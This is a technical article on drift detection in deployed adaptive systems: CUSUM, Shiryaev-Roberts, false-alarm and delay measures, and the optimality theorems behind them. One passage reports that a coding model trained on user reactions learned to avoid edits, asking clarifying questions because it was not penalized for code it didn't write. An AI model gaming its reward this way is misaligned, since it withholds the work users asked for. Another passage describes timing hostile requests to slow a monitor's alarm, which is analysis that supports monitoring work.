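# Drift detection in deployed adaptive systems: what optimality guarantees cover and what they leave out

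## How a drift detector watches a system that keeps learning

Drift detection means noticing, from data as they arrive, that the process generating them has changed. Engineers use it on deployed machine-learning systems, whose accuracy tends to fall as conditions depart from those reflected in the training data. The same statistical problem arose earlier in factories, which needed to know when a production line had begun to turn out bad parts. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which became a standard method in quality control. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, point out that nearly the same calculation is used in machine learning under the name Page-Hinkley test.

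Drift is hard to detect because data vary even when nothing has changed. Three failures in a row may mean that something broke, or they may be bad luck.

### Why a trained system goes stale

A predictive model summarizes how inputs and outcomes were related in the data used to build it. After deployment, it keeps applying that summary even if the relationship has changed.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score, fitted to records from 2016, to estimate which of its more than five million primary-care patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the original formula to later years and examined the patients it placed in the top tenth for risk. Of those scored in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those scored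 in 2020. The team put the rise in false positives at 18,288 people. Most of the fall from 18.3% to 14.3% came from the outcome becoming rarer among all patients (3.8% at the start, 3.0% at the end), since the share of true cases that the score caught stayed near 48%. The team found no significant drift until 2018.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the distribution of the inputs X, from real drift, a change in the probability of the outcome y given X. Its example is a reader who is looking for an apartment and wants news about housing. If the news site gets a new editor and the writing style shifts, the drift is virtual, because the inputs have changed but the reader still wants the same articles. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the drift is real, because articles that were relevant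 last week no longer are. This second change shows up only in the reader's reactions, not in the articles. Both kinds can happen at once, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls mixed drift. Some changes are sudden, some pass through a long period in which old and new behavior alternate, and some reverse, as seasonal ones do.

A detector that compares today's inputs with last month's needs no outcomes, but it can miss real drift entirely and can raise an alarm over a harmless change. One that tracks the model's errors responds to changes that affect performance, but it has to wait for outcomes, and in medicine that wait can be long. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems that nobody modified after deployment, and none kept its validation performance. Missing inputs and late data gave early signs of trouble, while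 outcome-based monitoring was delayed by paperwork.

### Five options and one visible outcome

A service might send each request to one of five options, such as language models from different providers, and then see whether that option succeeded. The option in use fails on 20% of requests until an unknown time ν, the change point, and on 30% from then on. How soon can the service detect the change?

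*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a router that sends each prompt to one of a small set of models and keeps learning from quality scores which model to prefer. The router gets bandit feedback, meaning it receives a quality score only for the model it chose.

Providers change their models without notice, sometimes without knowing it. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug that appeared on August 5, 2025 sent 0.8% of requests for one of its models to the wrong servers, and by the worst hour of August 31 the share had reached 16%. User complaints were at first hard to tell from the usual ones, and the company's own evaluations did not detect the problem. The next spring, early reports of a fault in its coding product again looked like normal variation, and internal tests did not at first reproduce it, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent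 Claude Code quality reports*. A service that depends on such a provider has to rely on its own record of successes and failures.

The error rate may rise from 0.2 to 0.3 because the provider altered the model (real drift) or because users began to send harder requests (virtual drift), and the record of successes and failures looks the same in both cases.

The *learner* chooses among the options and updates its estimates of them. The *monitored stream* is a sequence of numbers that the learner's work produces, here 1 for each failure and 0 for each success of the option in use. The *monitor* turns the stream into a running measure of evidence for a change. When that measure reaches a *threshold* h, the monitor raises an *alarm* at time T, which triggers a *response*. In Khan and Sadaoui's general scheme, the response is to retrain the model on a window of recent data and then empty the window.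 The service with five options might discard its old estimates and try all five again, or it might call an engineer.

A learner that keeps updating itself can still need a monitor, because without one it may take a very long time to catch up with a change. Suppose the service estimates an option's error rate by averaging everything it has seen. If the rate is 0.2 for 10,000 requests and then 0.3 for another 1,000, the estimate is only 0.209. Taberner-Miller's router avoids this by steadily discounting old data, so that an observation from 333 requests ago carries 37% of its original weight. But its estimates then never rest on more than a few hundred requests' worth of data, even when nothing has changed for months. A monitor lets the learner use its whole history until there is reason to drop it.

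A learner that updates itself is also harder to monitor, because its updates can change the data being monitored. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Through monitoring, the team noticed a drop in how often Composer made edits. The drop came from the training loop and did not require any change in what users wanted.

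### Evidence from a single request

Suppose for now that the two error rates are known. Then each outcome carries a definite amount of evidence. A failure is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 times as likely after the change as before it, and a success is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 times as likely. Because independent pieces of evidence multiply, it is easier to take logarithms and add. The result is the log-likelihood ratio, log f1(x)/f0(x), where f0 and f1 are the distributions before and after the change:

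- a failure contributes log 1.5 = +0.4055
- a success contributes log 0.875 = −0.1335

This score is useful because its average changes sign when the error rate rises. Before the change, one request in five fails, and the average score per request is 0.2 × 0.4055 − 0.8 × 0.1335 = −0.0257. After the change, three in ten fail, and the average is 0.3 × 0.4055 − 0.7 × 0.1335 = +0.0282. A running total of the scores therefore tends to fall before the change and rise after it. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the general rule that the average is negative before a change and positive after it whenever the two distributions differ.

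The size of the upward drift, 0.0282 here, is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of f1 from f0. It is the average evidence per observation, in log-likelihood units, that the data come from f1 and not from f0. The downward drift of 0.0257 is the divergence of f0 from f1, and the two need not be equal. A single failure moves the total as much as 14 average requests do after the change, so the climb is hard to see at first.

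Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's did in its first weeks, and all of those requests fail, an error rate of 0.2 rises to only 0.2064. The KL divergence is then about 0.00013, so each request provides less than 1/200 of the evidence it does in the running example.

### The CUSUM recursion

A plain running total has an obvious flaw. After 1,000 requests at the old error rate it stands, on average, near −26, and it would then take some 900 requests at the new rate just to climb back to zero. CUSUM removes the flaw by never letting the total go below zero:

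W = max(0, W + evidence)

The sum W starts at zero. The monitor updates it after every outcome and raises an alarm the first time W reaches h. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, justifies the floor on the grounds that a deterioration in patients' results should show up quickly, even just after a series of good ones. Hospitals use the same recursion with the same kind of weights. In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, the two rates are the baseline failure rate and the smallest failure rate that the hospital would find unacceptable.

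Ten requests are enough to show the mechanics.

| Request | Outcome | Evidence | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | success | −0.134 | 0 |
| 2 | failure | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | success | −0.134 | 0.272 |
| 4 | success | −0.134 | 0.138 |
| 5 | success | −0.134 | 0.005 |
| 6 | success | −0.134 | 0 |
| 7 | failure | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 8 | failure | +0.405 | 0.811 |
| 9 | success | −0.134 | 0.677 |
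| 10 | failure | +0.405 | 1.083 |

The floor takes effect at requests 1 and 6. The failure at request 2 no longer affects the sum by request 6, because the four successes in a row outweigh it. The three failures from request 7 on are close enough together for the sum to build up. The alarm comes at request 8 with h = 0.5 and at request 10 with h = 1.

Neither threshold would work in practice. At an error rate of 0.2, two failures in a row are common, and with h = 0.5 any such pair triggers the alarm.

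### What a higher threshold costs

Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of the threshold h with a simulated stream whose mean shifts slightly after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the shift. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112, long before the shift. Because this is a single run, it shows the direction of the trade-off between detection speed and false alarms but gives little information about its size.

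For the running example one can work out the size. A failure adds 3.04 times what a success subtracts. Rounding that to 3 gives a simpler CUSUM that adds three points for a failure, takes off one for a success and moves only on whole numbers. Let E(w) be the expected number of further requests until an alarm when the sum stands at w, and let p be the error rate. Then

E(w) = 1 + p·E(w + 3) + (1 − p)·E(max(0, w − 1)),

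with E equal to zero at the threshold and above. Solving these equations with p = 0.2 gives the average run length (ARL), the expected number of requests until an alarm when no change ever occurs. Solving them with p = 0.3 gives the expected delay after a change that arrives while the sum is at zero. If the sum already stands above zero at that moment, the alarm comes sooner.

| Threshold | ARL, with no change | Expected delay after the change |
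| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 points (h about 2) | 228 requests | 47 requests |
| 30 points (h about 4) | about 2,650 requests | 118 requests |

Doubling the threshold makes false alarms almost twelve times rarer and detection two and a half times slower. If 10,000 requests a day go to this option and the monitor restarts after each alarm, the lower threshold produces around 44 false alarms a day and the higher one fewer than four. However, the service suffers about 12 extra failures before the alarm with the higher threshold, compared with about 5 with the lower one. The higher threshold looks better for most services, but it would be worse if each failure did serious damage.

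Operators who get this wrong tend to err toward too many alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. Each detector compared a daily batch of inputs with a reference set. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch held 50 records, but on fewer than two days on average when each held 200. The threshold was the customary industry value in both cases, and the alarms fell only because larger batches have less sampling noise. Singh also reports that a stricter significance level reduced both false alarms and the detection of real drift, but the evidence for this is weak because the paper's detailed counts for the drift-free runs are identical at both levels.

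Two detectors with similar false-alarm rates can differ greatly in how much drift they catch. A kernel-based test called maximum mean discrepancy almost never raised a false alarm, but it also almost never detected the drift that Singh then introduced. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, gave false alarms on fewer than one day in thirty and flagged as many as 90% of the days with drift. It was well suited to this drift, which was in a single feature, age.

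## How the theory measures false alarms and delay

A detector is optimal if no other detector finds changes faster without raising more false alarms. Detection speed and false alarm frequency can each be measured in several ways, and a detector that is optimal by one measure may not be optimal by another.

### What an average run length promises

The usual requirement on false alarms is that the average run length (ARL) be at least some number γ. In symbols, ARL = E∞[T] ≥ γ, where T is the time of the alarm and the subscript ∞ means that the change never comes. According to *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015), the frequency of false alarms is roughly 1/ARL. If a monitor restarts after each alarm, its ARL is the average time between false alarms.

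A detector with an ARL of 10,000 can raise a false alarm well before the 10,000th observation. While nothing changes, the CUSUM statistic keeps falling back to zero, and each fresh start has the same small chance of ending in an alarm. The number of starts until an alarm therefore follows a geometric distribution, like the number of throws of a die until the first six. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* (Pollak and Tartakovsky, 2007) shows that as the threshold rises, the waiting time divided by its mean tends to an exponential distribution, the continuous version of the geometric. This holds for CUSUM and for the closely related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible time of change, whereas CUSUM keeps only the strongest. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean. In the paper's simulations,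 with 100,000 runs at each of several thresholds, a CUSUM with a mean run length of 397.2 had a standard deviation of 396.8.

If the waiting time until a false alarm is geometric and the ARL is 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 observations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. About half of such monitors raise a false alarm by observation 6,931. A company that runs 500 of them at once, each with one observation per step, gets a false alarm about every 20 steps.

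The 30-point CUSUM in the running example has an ARL of about 2,650, so at 10,000 requests a day, a day without a false alarm occurs about once every six weeks. The service would need an ARL of about a million to reduce the chance of a false alarm on a given day to 1%.

Pollak and Tartakovsky conclude from their result that the ARL fully describes false alarms when the waiting time is exponential, because the mean of an exponential distribution determines the whole distribution. That is a good reason to describe a CUSUM by its ARL. But an optimality theorem compares CUSUM with every rule that meets the same ARL requirement, and other rules need not have exponential waiting times.

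### Bad rules with large averages

A rule that ignores the data can still have an ARL above γ. One such rule tosses a coin, then raises an alarm at the first observation on heads and waits for 2γ observations on tails. Its ARL is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2γ = γ + ½. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, calls this an early-alarm lottery. The 30-point CUSUM, by contrast, cannot raise an alarm before the tenth request, and at the old error rate the chance that the first ten requests all fail is about one in ten million.

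As Ramdas notes, Mei (2008) had already emphasized that a large ARL can hide a substantial risk of early false alarms. Mei's critique used a mixing distribution, which treats the parameters of the pre-change distribution as random. In such a model a detector can have a short delay and an infinite ARL. Suppose the service with five options knows only that an option's normal error rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, and its monitor raises an alarm at the first failure. At an error rate of p the expected wait for an alarm is 1/p. The ARL is the average of 1/p over that range, which is infinite because rates near zero bring very long waits. After the error rate rises to 0.3, the monitor needs only 3.3 requests on average to raise an alarm. Judged by ARL and delay alone, the monitor looks close to perfect, but more than half the time it gives a false alarm within eight requests.

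Chan and Lai, replying to Mei, proposed a Bayesian alternative to the mixing distribution and discussed how to compute the ARL in complex systems and what might serve better. Another remedy is to limit false alarms over every stretch of the stream. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a way to measure this, using the largest probability of a false alarm within any m successive observations. Lai had shown in 1998 that, for a suitable m, a limit on this probability is stricter than ARL ≥ γ. The difference is huge for the lottery but small in practice for CUSUM. When CUSUM's ARL is 10,000, Pollak and Tartakovsky's approximation gives a false-alarm probability of about 1% for any 100 successive observations.

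A detector can also have an infinite ARL because it never raises a false alarm. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, considers a stream that repeats one unknown value until the change and varies afterward. A detector that raises an alarm the first time two neighboring observations differ never does so before the change. Its expected delay is at most 2/β, where β is the probability that two observations made after the change differ.

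The same paper contains a more troubling rule. Its ARL is within two observations of any chosen γ, but its expected delay is at most two observations, regardless of when the change occurs or what data came before it. Each observation includes an infinite row of bits. Before the change, one bit in an unknown position is always 1 and the others are fair coin tosses. After the change, all the bits are fair. The rule uses a random number included in the first observation to pick a position, and raises an alarm the first time the bit there is 0. If no 0 appears, it raises an alarm at a deadline equal to γ divided by the probability of picking that position.

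Suppose γ is 10,000 and the stuck bit is in a position that the rule picks once in 1,000 runs. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the rule watches a fair bit and gives a false alarm after about two observations. In the remaining run, it watches the stuck bit and waits for the deadline, 10 million observations away. The average time to a false alarm is about 10,002 observations. After the change every bit is fair, so the alarm comes within two observations on average.

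This is surprising, because no test on a fixed number of observations can tell the two situations apart. The stuck bit could be in any of infinitely many positions, and in a finite sample some fair bits will show only 1s by chance. Ramdas proves that the worst-case false-alarm probability of any such test is at least as high as its probability of detecting the change.

The example is artificial because it needs infinitely many candidates for the pre-change distribution, and for each candidate a single 0 in the right place would be conclusive. With one known pair f0 and f1 and a finite KL divergence between them, the worst-case delay must grow with log γ even under an ARL requirement alone. This may not hold when the pre-change distribution is unknown, as it usually is for a deployed system.

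### A limit on early alarms

Ramdas therefore adds a condition to ARL ≥ γ. When nothing changes, the chance of a false alarm by step n must be at most n/γ:

P∞(T ≤ n) ≤ n/γ for every n.

This stops a rule from offsetting many early false alarms with a few extremely long waits. The table compares a geometric waiting time with the lottery for γ = 10,000.

| Observations | Chance of a false alarm by then, geometric | Same, lottery | Limit n/γ |
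| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 50% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 50% | 100% |

The rule with the stuck bit fails too, since in the case above it gives a false alarm at the first observation with a probability of almost one half. The ARL requirement is still needed alongside the new condition, because a rule that picks its alarm time uniformly at random from the first γ observations meets the limit at every step but has an ARL of only (γ + 1)/2. Together, the two conditions exclude the impossible rules, and a change is quickly detectable only if a sequential test could tell the distributions apart.

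The limit of n/γ on the chance of a false alarm by step n may not hold when operators use the data to decide how long to watch. Ramdas's work on e-detectors includes a rule with γ = 10 that follows one of two equally likely courses and reveals which one at the first step. On the early course it raises an alarm at a random step from 1 to 5, and on the late course at step 20. The chance of an alarm by step n never exceeds n/10. But an operator who watches for five steps on the early course and one step on the late course watches for three steps on average and gets a false alarm half the time, where n/γ would suggest 30%. A stronger condition limits the chance of a false alarm to the expected length of the watch divided by γ, however the operator uses the data so far to decide when to stop. Ramdas proves that a rule satisfies this condition exactly when it can be obtained from an e-detector,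 a detector built from sums of betting-style evidence.

### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

A stricter approach limits the total probability of a false alarm over an endless stream, P∞(T < ∞) ≤ α. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a detector cannot meet this limit and also have a finite ARL. If there is some chance that no false alarm ever comes, the average wait for one is infinite, so a detector with a finite ARL is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

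When the probability of ever raising a false alarm is capped at α, the detection delay grows with the age of the stream. The total of α has to cover all future times, so the share available for a change that begins at time k must shrink slightly faster than 1/k. With a smaller share, the monitor needs more evidence before it raises an alarm, and the amount grows roughly as log k. For a change at a late time ν, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas obtain a delay of about log ν divided by the KL divergence. If the requirement is instead an ARL of at least γ, the delay is about log γ divided by the KL divergence, however late the change comes. They show that no detector can improve on either figure in a suitable asymptotic setting.

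In the running example the KL divergence is 0.0282, so with a limit on the total false-alarm probability, every tenfold increase in the time before the change adds about 82 requests to the delay. A plain running total with an alarm at log(1/α) also keeps that probability below α, but it does much worse on delay, which grows by almost one request for each request before the change.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend limiting the total probability of a false alarm where one would have unacceptable consequences, and using the ARL where occasional false alarms are tolerable. They are tolerable for a service that only tries all five options again after an alarm. If an alarm shut the service down, the slower monitor might be worth using.

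### Three measures of delay

Let ν be the number of observations before the change, so that an alarm at a later time T has a delay of T − ν. The expected delay depends on ν, and no rule that meets an ARL requirement minimizes it for every ν (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of Gary Lorden's work). The theory therefore has to summarize these expected delays in one number, and three ways of doing so are common.

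- Shiryaev's delay is E[T − ν | T > ν], where ν is random, with a known distribution, and independent of the data. In Shiryaev's own version the change has the same chance of coming at every step.
- Pollak's conditional delay is the largest value, over all ν, of Eν[T − ν | T > ν]. It takes the worst time of change but averages over the data that came before.
- Lorden's worst-case delay is the largest value, over all ν and all possible data X1, …, Xν, of Eν[(T − ν)⁺ | X1, …, Xν]. The plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay, and "all possible" leaves out data that have probability zero.

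For the 30-point CUSUM, the expected delay is longest when the data before the change leave the sum at zero, so Lorden's delay is 118 requests. Pollak's is also 118, because the sum starts at zero and the change may occur as soon as monitoring begins. If the change occurs long after the start, the sum is on average a few points above zero and the expected delay is about a tenth shorter. Shiryaev also proposed a measure for this situation, the stationary average delay, which applies when the monitor restarts after every false alarm and the change occurs in the distant future.

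The choice of measure can change which detector ranks higher. Ramdas examines a Shewhart chart, which judges each observation on its own, for normal data whose mean rises by one standard deviation. The ordinary chart has a 1% chance of a false alarm at every observation and an ARL of 100. A fast-start version has a 10% chance at the first observation and 0.9% at each later one, which also gives an ARL of 100. If the change is present from the start, the fast-start chart has a 39% chance of detecting it at the first observation, while no rule that satisfies the n/γ limit can exceed 9%. Its expected delay is then 8.1 observations, compared with 10.8 for the ordinary chart. But Lorden's delay is 11.5 for the fast-start chart and 10.8 for the ordinary one, because the fast-start chart is less sensitive after the first observation.

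People in quality control often report the ARL together with the expected delay for a change at the very start of monitoring. The fast-start chart comes out clearly ahead on those two figures. Kenett and Pollak (2012) warn in *On assessing the performance of sequential procedures for detecting a change* that the two figures do "not tell the whole story".

### Changes that the data themselves set off

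For any rule, Lorden's delay is at least as long as Pollak's, which is at least as long as Shiryaev's. Critics have therefore found Lorden's measure too pessimistic, since it assumes the least favorable data that could precede a change. Moustakides (2008) replies in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited* that the measures rest on different assumptions about what causes the change.

In this model, the change comes right after observation t with a probability π_t that may depend on everything observed so far. This probability is the product π_t = ϖ_t · p_t, where ϖ_t is the overall probability of a change at that time and p_t, which has an average of 1, describes how that probability is spread over the possible histories. The performance measure is always the expected delay given that the alarm comes after the change.

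If p_t equals 1 for every history, the data do not influence when the change occurs. The measure is then Shiryaev's if ϖ_t is known. If ϖ_t is unknown, the worst choice puts all the probability on the time with the longest expected delay, which gives Pollak's measure. If p_t is also unknown, the worst choice puts all the probability on one time and, at that time, on the history from which detection takes longest, which gives Lorden's measure. Unlike Pollak's measure, Lorden's therefore allows the change to depend on the data.

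Moustakides argues that the assumption is often false. Sensors that monitor a building for damage also record the earthquake that causes it, and the behavior of financial data may change after a major event that everyone has seen.

It is also doubtful for a service whose users react to it. A group that wants to send requests designed to fail, and can follow the service's results, would do best to start after a run of successes, when the evidence for a change is lowest. Against the 30-point CUSUM, this delays the alarm by only about a dozen requests compared with starting at a random moment, because the sum cannot fall below zero. Against a plain running total, which has no such floor, the group could delay the alarm as much as it liked by waiting to start. Reactions can also make the alarm come sooner. If a string of failures leads users to send harder requests, or leads the provider to alter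 the model, the change arrives when the sum is already high. Lorden's measure covers both kinds of reaction.

It does not cover every kind of reaction, though, because in Moustakides's model the data can influence only when the change happens. An opponent who pauses whenever the sum climbs and resumes when it has fallen is outside the model, because the observations no longer follow f1 from the change onward. Lorden's measure may also overstate the delay if the data influence the change only slightly. Moustakides mentions intermediate cases, such as a known ϖ_t with an unknown p_t, but leaves them aside because the resulting criteria are complicated.

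He does work out one case in which the change can happen only at certain observable events. The best detector is then a CUSUM whose sum can fall below zero between events. It resets a negative sum to zero only when an event occurs. This detector is faster than the ordinary CUSUM, but the difference is noticeable only if the events are rare. A service could use it if its provider changed models only on announced dates. The ordinary CUSUM is safer for changes that come without notice.

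The same reasoning applies to simulations. Fixing the time of the change in advance, or drawing it at random without regard to the data, assumes that p_t equals 1. Moustakides expects such comparisons to favor detectors designed for that assumption. Xie and colleagues illustrate thresholds on a stream that shifts at a preset time, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas compare their detectors with older ones on streams that do the same. Their results describe changes that don't depend on the data, such as a hardware fault. A service that expects users or opponents to react should also simulate changes that begin when the monitor would be slowest to detect them. For CUSUM, this is any moment when the sum is zero, but finding the worst moment for a detector with a longer memory may require a separate search.

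## What is proved about CUSUM, worked through for a Gaussian mean shift

Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 without proof that it was the best rule, and Xie and colleagues describe it as a heuristic whose optimality emerged later. Statisticians proved several optimality theorems for it between 1971 and 1998, and a claim that CUSUM is "optimal" may rest on any of them. The theorems use different measures of delay, and some hold at every false-alarm rate while others hold only in the limit as false alarms become very rare.

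### Lorden's limit and the exact theorem

Fix a required ARL of γ and consider every rule that meets it, however complicated. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, asked how short the worst-case delay of such a rule can be. His answer applies as γ tends to infinity. The shortest possible delay then behaves like

log γ / KL,

where KL is the divergence of f1 from f0, the average evidence per observation after the change. "Behaves like" means that the ratio of the two quantities tends to 1. CUSUM with a threshold of h = log γ meets the ARL requirement, and its delay behaves in the same way.

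Lorden's theorem covers only the limit as the ARL γ goes to infinity, but every real monitor has a finite ARL. The theorem therefore allows for a rule that easily beats CUSUM at γ = 1,000 and loses its advantage only as γ grows. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proves that no such rule exists. For every γ above 1, if the threshold gives CUSUM an ARL of exactly γ, no rule with an ARL of at least γ has a shorter Lorden delay.

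The exact theorem is for a slightly modified CUSUM, in which the floor applies to the previous value of the sum but not to the new one, so the new value can be negative. Both versions raise the alarm at the same time if the threshold is positive, so the difference matters only for monitors with very short ARLs.

Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, proved the same theorem using a game. One player chooses an alarm rule, and the other, nature, chooses when the change occurs and may base that choice on the data so far. Ritov constructs a randomized strategy for nature against which CUSUM is the best reply. A rule with a shorter worst-case delay at the same ARL would be a better reply, so no such rule exists. The proof requires nature to make the change when the CUSUM statistic is zero, because CUSUM is slowest to detect a change from there.

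### Pollak's delay and the Shiryaev-Roberts procedures

Pollak's conditional delay averages over the data before the change, and for some rules it is shorter than Lorden's. A rule that does worse than CUSUM on Lorden's measure could therefore do better on Pollak's. According to Xie and colleagues, Lai limited this possible gain in 1998 by proving that log γ / KL is also a lower bound for Pollak's delay in the limit. CUSUM has the same delay on both measures, so it is optimal on both in this limit.

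There are three grades of such optimality. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, define them by comparing a rule's delay with the best possible delay as γ tends to infinity:

- *First-order* optimality means that the ratio of the two delays tends to 1.
- *Second-order* optimality means that their difference stays bounded.
- *Third-order* optimality means that their difference tends to zero.

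First-order optimality is a weak property. Suppose the best possible delays at three increasing values of γ are 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 observations, and a rule takes 10, 100 and 1,000 observations longer. The ratio of the rule's delay to the best possible delay falls from 1.1 to 1.001, approaching 1 as first-order optimality requires, even though the gap between them keeps growing. Second-order optimality rules out a gap that grows without bound, but the gap may still be large.

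The finer grades matter for the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible time of change. Its statistic R starts at zero and follows the recursion

R = (1 + R) · f1(x)/f0(x),

and the monitor raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold A. In the running example, a failure multiplies 1 + R by 1.5 and a success multiplies it by 0.875. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, a review of Lai's work, list the procedure as second-order optimal for Pollak's delay.

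The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is slowest to detect a change at the very start, when its statistic R has had no time to build up. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) gave a rule that is third-order optimal, meaning that the gap between its worst-case conditional delay and the best possible shrinks to zero as false alarms become rarer. The rule draws the starting value of R from the distribution that R settles into after a long time without an alarm, which makes the expected delay the same whenever the change comes. According to Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, engineers had not used the rule by 2011 because that distribution rarely has a simple formula. A later variant, SR-r, starts R at a fixed, carefully chosen value r and is also third-order optimal.

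There is still no general theorem of exact optimality for Pollak's measure like the one for CUSUM. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky present two examples in which SR-r is optimal and Pollak's randomized rule is not, contrary to some statisticians' conjecture that the randomized rule was exactly optimal. They called the general problem unsolved in 2011, and the results for Pollak's measure in the review by Tartakovsky and colleagues are still asymptotic.

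The original Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is provably and exactly optimal under a different measure, stationary average delay, which applies to changes in the distant future. Its delay by this measure is the shortest at every γ.

### Why a threshold of log γ is enough

The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic R also gives a short proof that a CUSUM with threshold log γ has an ARL of at least γ. Before the change, the likelihood ratio f1(x)/f0(x) averages 1. In the running example, 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. Given the current value of R, the next value therefore averages 1 + R, so R minus the number of observations is a martingale with mean zero.

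Under conditions that hold here, a fair game stopped at the alarm still has mean zero. The expected value of R at the alarm therefore equals the expected number of observations until the alarm, which is the ARL. Since R is at least A at the alarm, the ARL is at least A.

While the CUSUM sum is positive, its exponential is the largest of the likelihood ratios that R adds up, one for each possible time of change. Because the ratios are positive, the largest cannot exceed their total. CUSUM with threshold log γ therefore never raises an alarm before Shiryaev-Roberts with threshold γ, so its ARL is also at least γ.

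The expected detection delay is longest when the change comes while the sum is at zero. The sum then gains KL per observation on average, so it needs about log γ / KL observations to reach log γ, and the floor at zero can only shorten this time. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, give exact bounds for a running total with bounded steps and no floor. The expected time to reach a threshold h is between h/KL and (h + s)/KL, where s is the largest possible step.

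For the service with five options, s is 0.4055, the evidence from one failure. With γ = 1,000, the plain total takes between 245 and 260 requests on average to reach the threshold, so CUSUM's worst-case delay is at most 260. As γ grows, s stays the same and makes up a smaller share of this bound.

### Why no rule can do better

*Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), which applies CUSUM in quantum physics, cites Theorem 2 of Lorden's article for the delay that CUSUM attains and Theorem 3 for the limit on every other rule's delay. Ram and Ramdas prove such a limit for a more general problem, in which the distribution before the change is unknown. For a single known pair f0 and f1, their argument runs as follows.

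If we divide the stream into blocks of m observations, each block has some chance of a false alarm, given no earlier alarm. If that chance were above m/γ in every block, the monitor would last fewer than γ/m blocks on average, and its ARL would be below γ. So if the ARL is at least γ, the chance must be m/γ or less in at least one block.

Now suppose the change comes at the start of the quiet block. Any series of observations is e^S times as likely after the change as before it, where S is the total evidence in the series. This relation, called the *change of measure*, turns a limit on false alarms into a limit on early detection. After the change, the probability of an alarm in the block with total evidence of at most c is at most e^c · m/γ.

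Choose m to be 10% below log γ / KL, and c to be 5% below log γ. There are then two ways for the alarm to come within the block:

- The evidence is at most c. The probability is at most m · γ^(−0.05), which tends to zero, because m grows only like log γ.
- The evidence exceeds c. After m observations it averages only 0.9 · log γ, and by the law of large numbers it rarely gets as far as 0.95 · log γ.

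Neither is likely when γ is very large, so the delay is almost always at least m. The margins of 10% and 5% can be made arbitrarily small, which gives the bound. It holds for Pollak's delay and therefore for Lorden's, which is always at least as long.

Lai's extension of the theory to dependent data relies on the same two halves. The evidence from an observation becomes the log ratio of its conditional densities, given all earlier observations. Lai's conditions, as Tartakovsky and colleagues state them, require the average evidence per observation after the change to settle to a positive constant I, which replaces KL. If the average is unlikely to rise far above I, whatever the earlier data, no rule can achieve a delay shorter than log γ / I in the limit. If it is also unlikely to fall far below I, CUSUM with a threshold of log γ attains that delay.

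The guarantee for this extension is only first-order, and it requires knowing the conditional densities both before and after the change. The simple recursion also generally fails, so the monitor has to compare many possible times of change at each step. Lai proposed considering only times within a recent window.

He also showed that under a stricter limit on false alarms, which bounds the probability of one within any window of a given length, CUSUM restricted to such a window is first-order optimal for every time of change, not only the worst one.

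### A shift in a Gaussian mean

Suppose a measurement x has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and its mean rises from 0 to δ. The evidence from one measurement is

log f1(x)/f0(x) = (δ/σ²) · (x − δ/2).

The factor δ/σ² in the log-likelihood ratio only changes the units, so CUSUM can add up x − δ/2. Subtracting δ/2, called the slack, makes the sum drift downward before the change but still lets it drift upward afterward. The KL divergence is (δ/σ)²/2, which is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.005 for a shift a tenth as large. The smaller shift takes 100 times as many observations to yield the same evidence on average.

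With γ = 1,000, log γ is 6.91. The first-order formula gives a delay of 13.8 observations for the 1σ shift and 1,382 for the 0.1σ shift.

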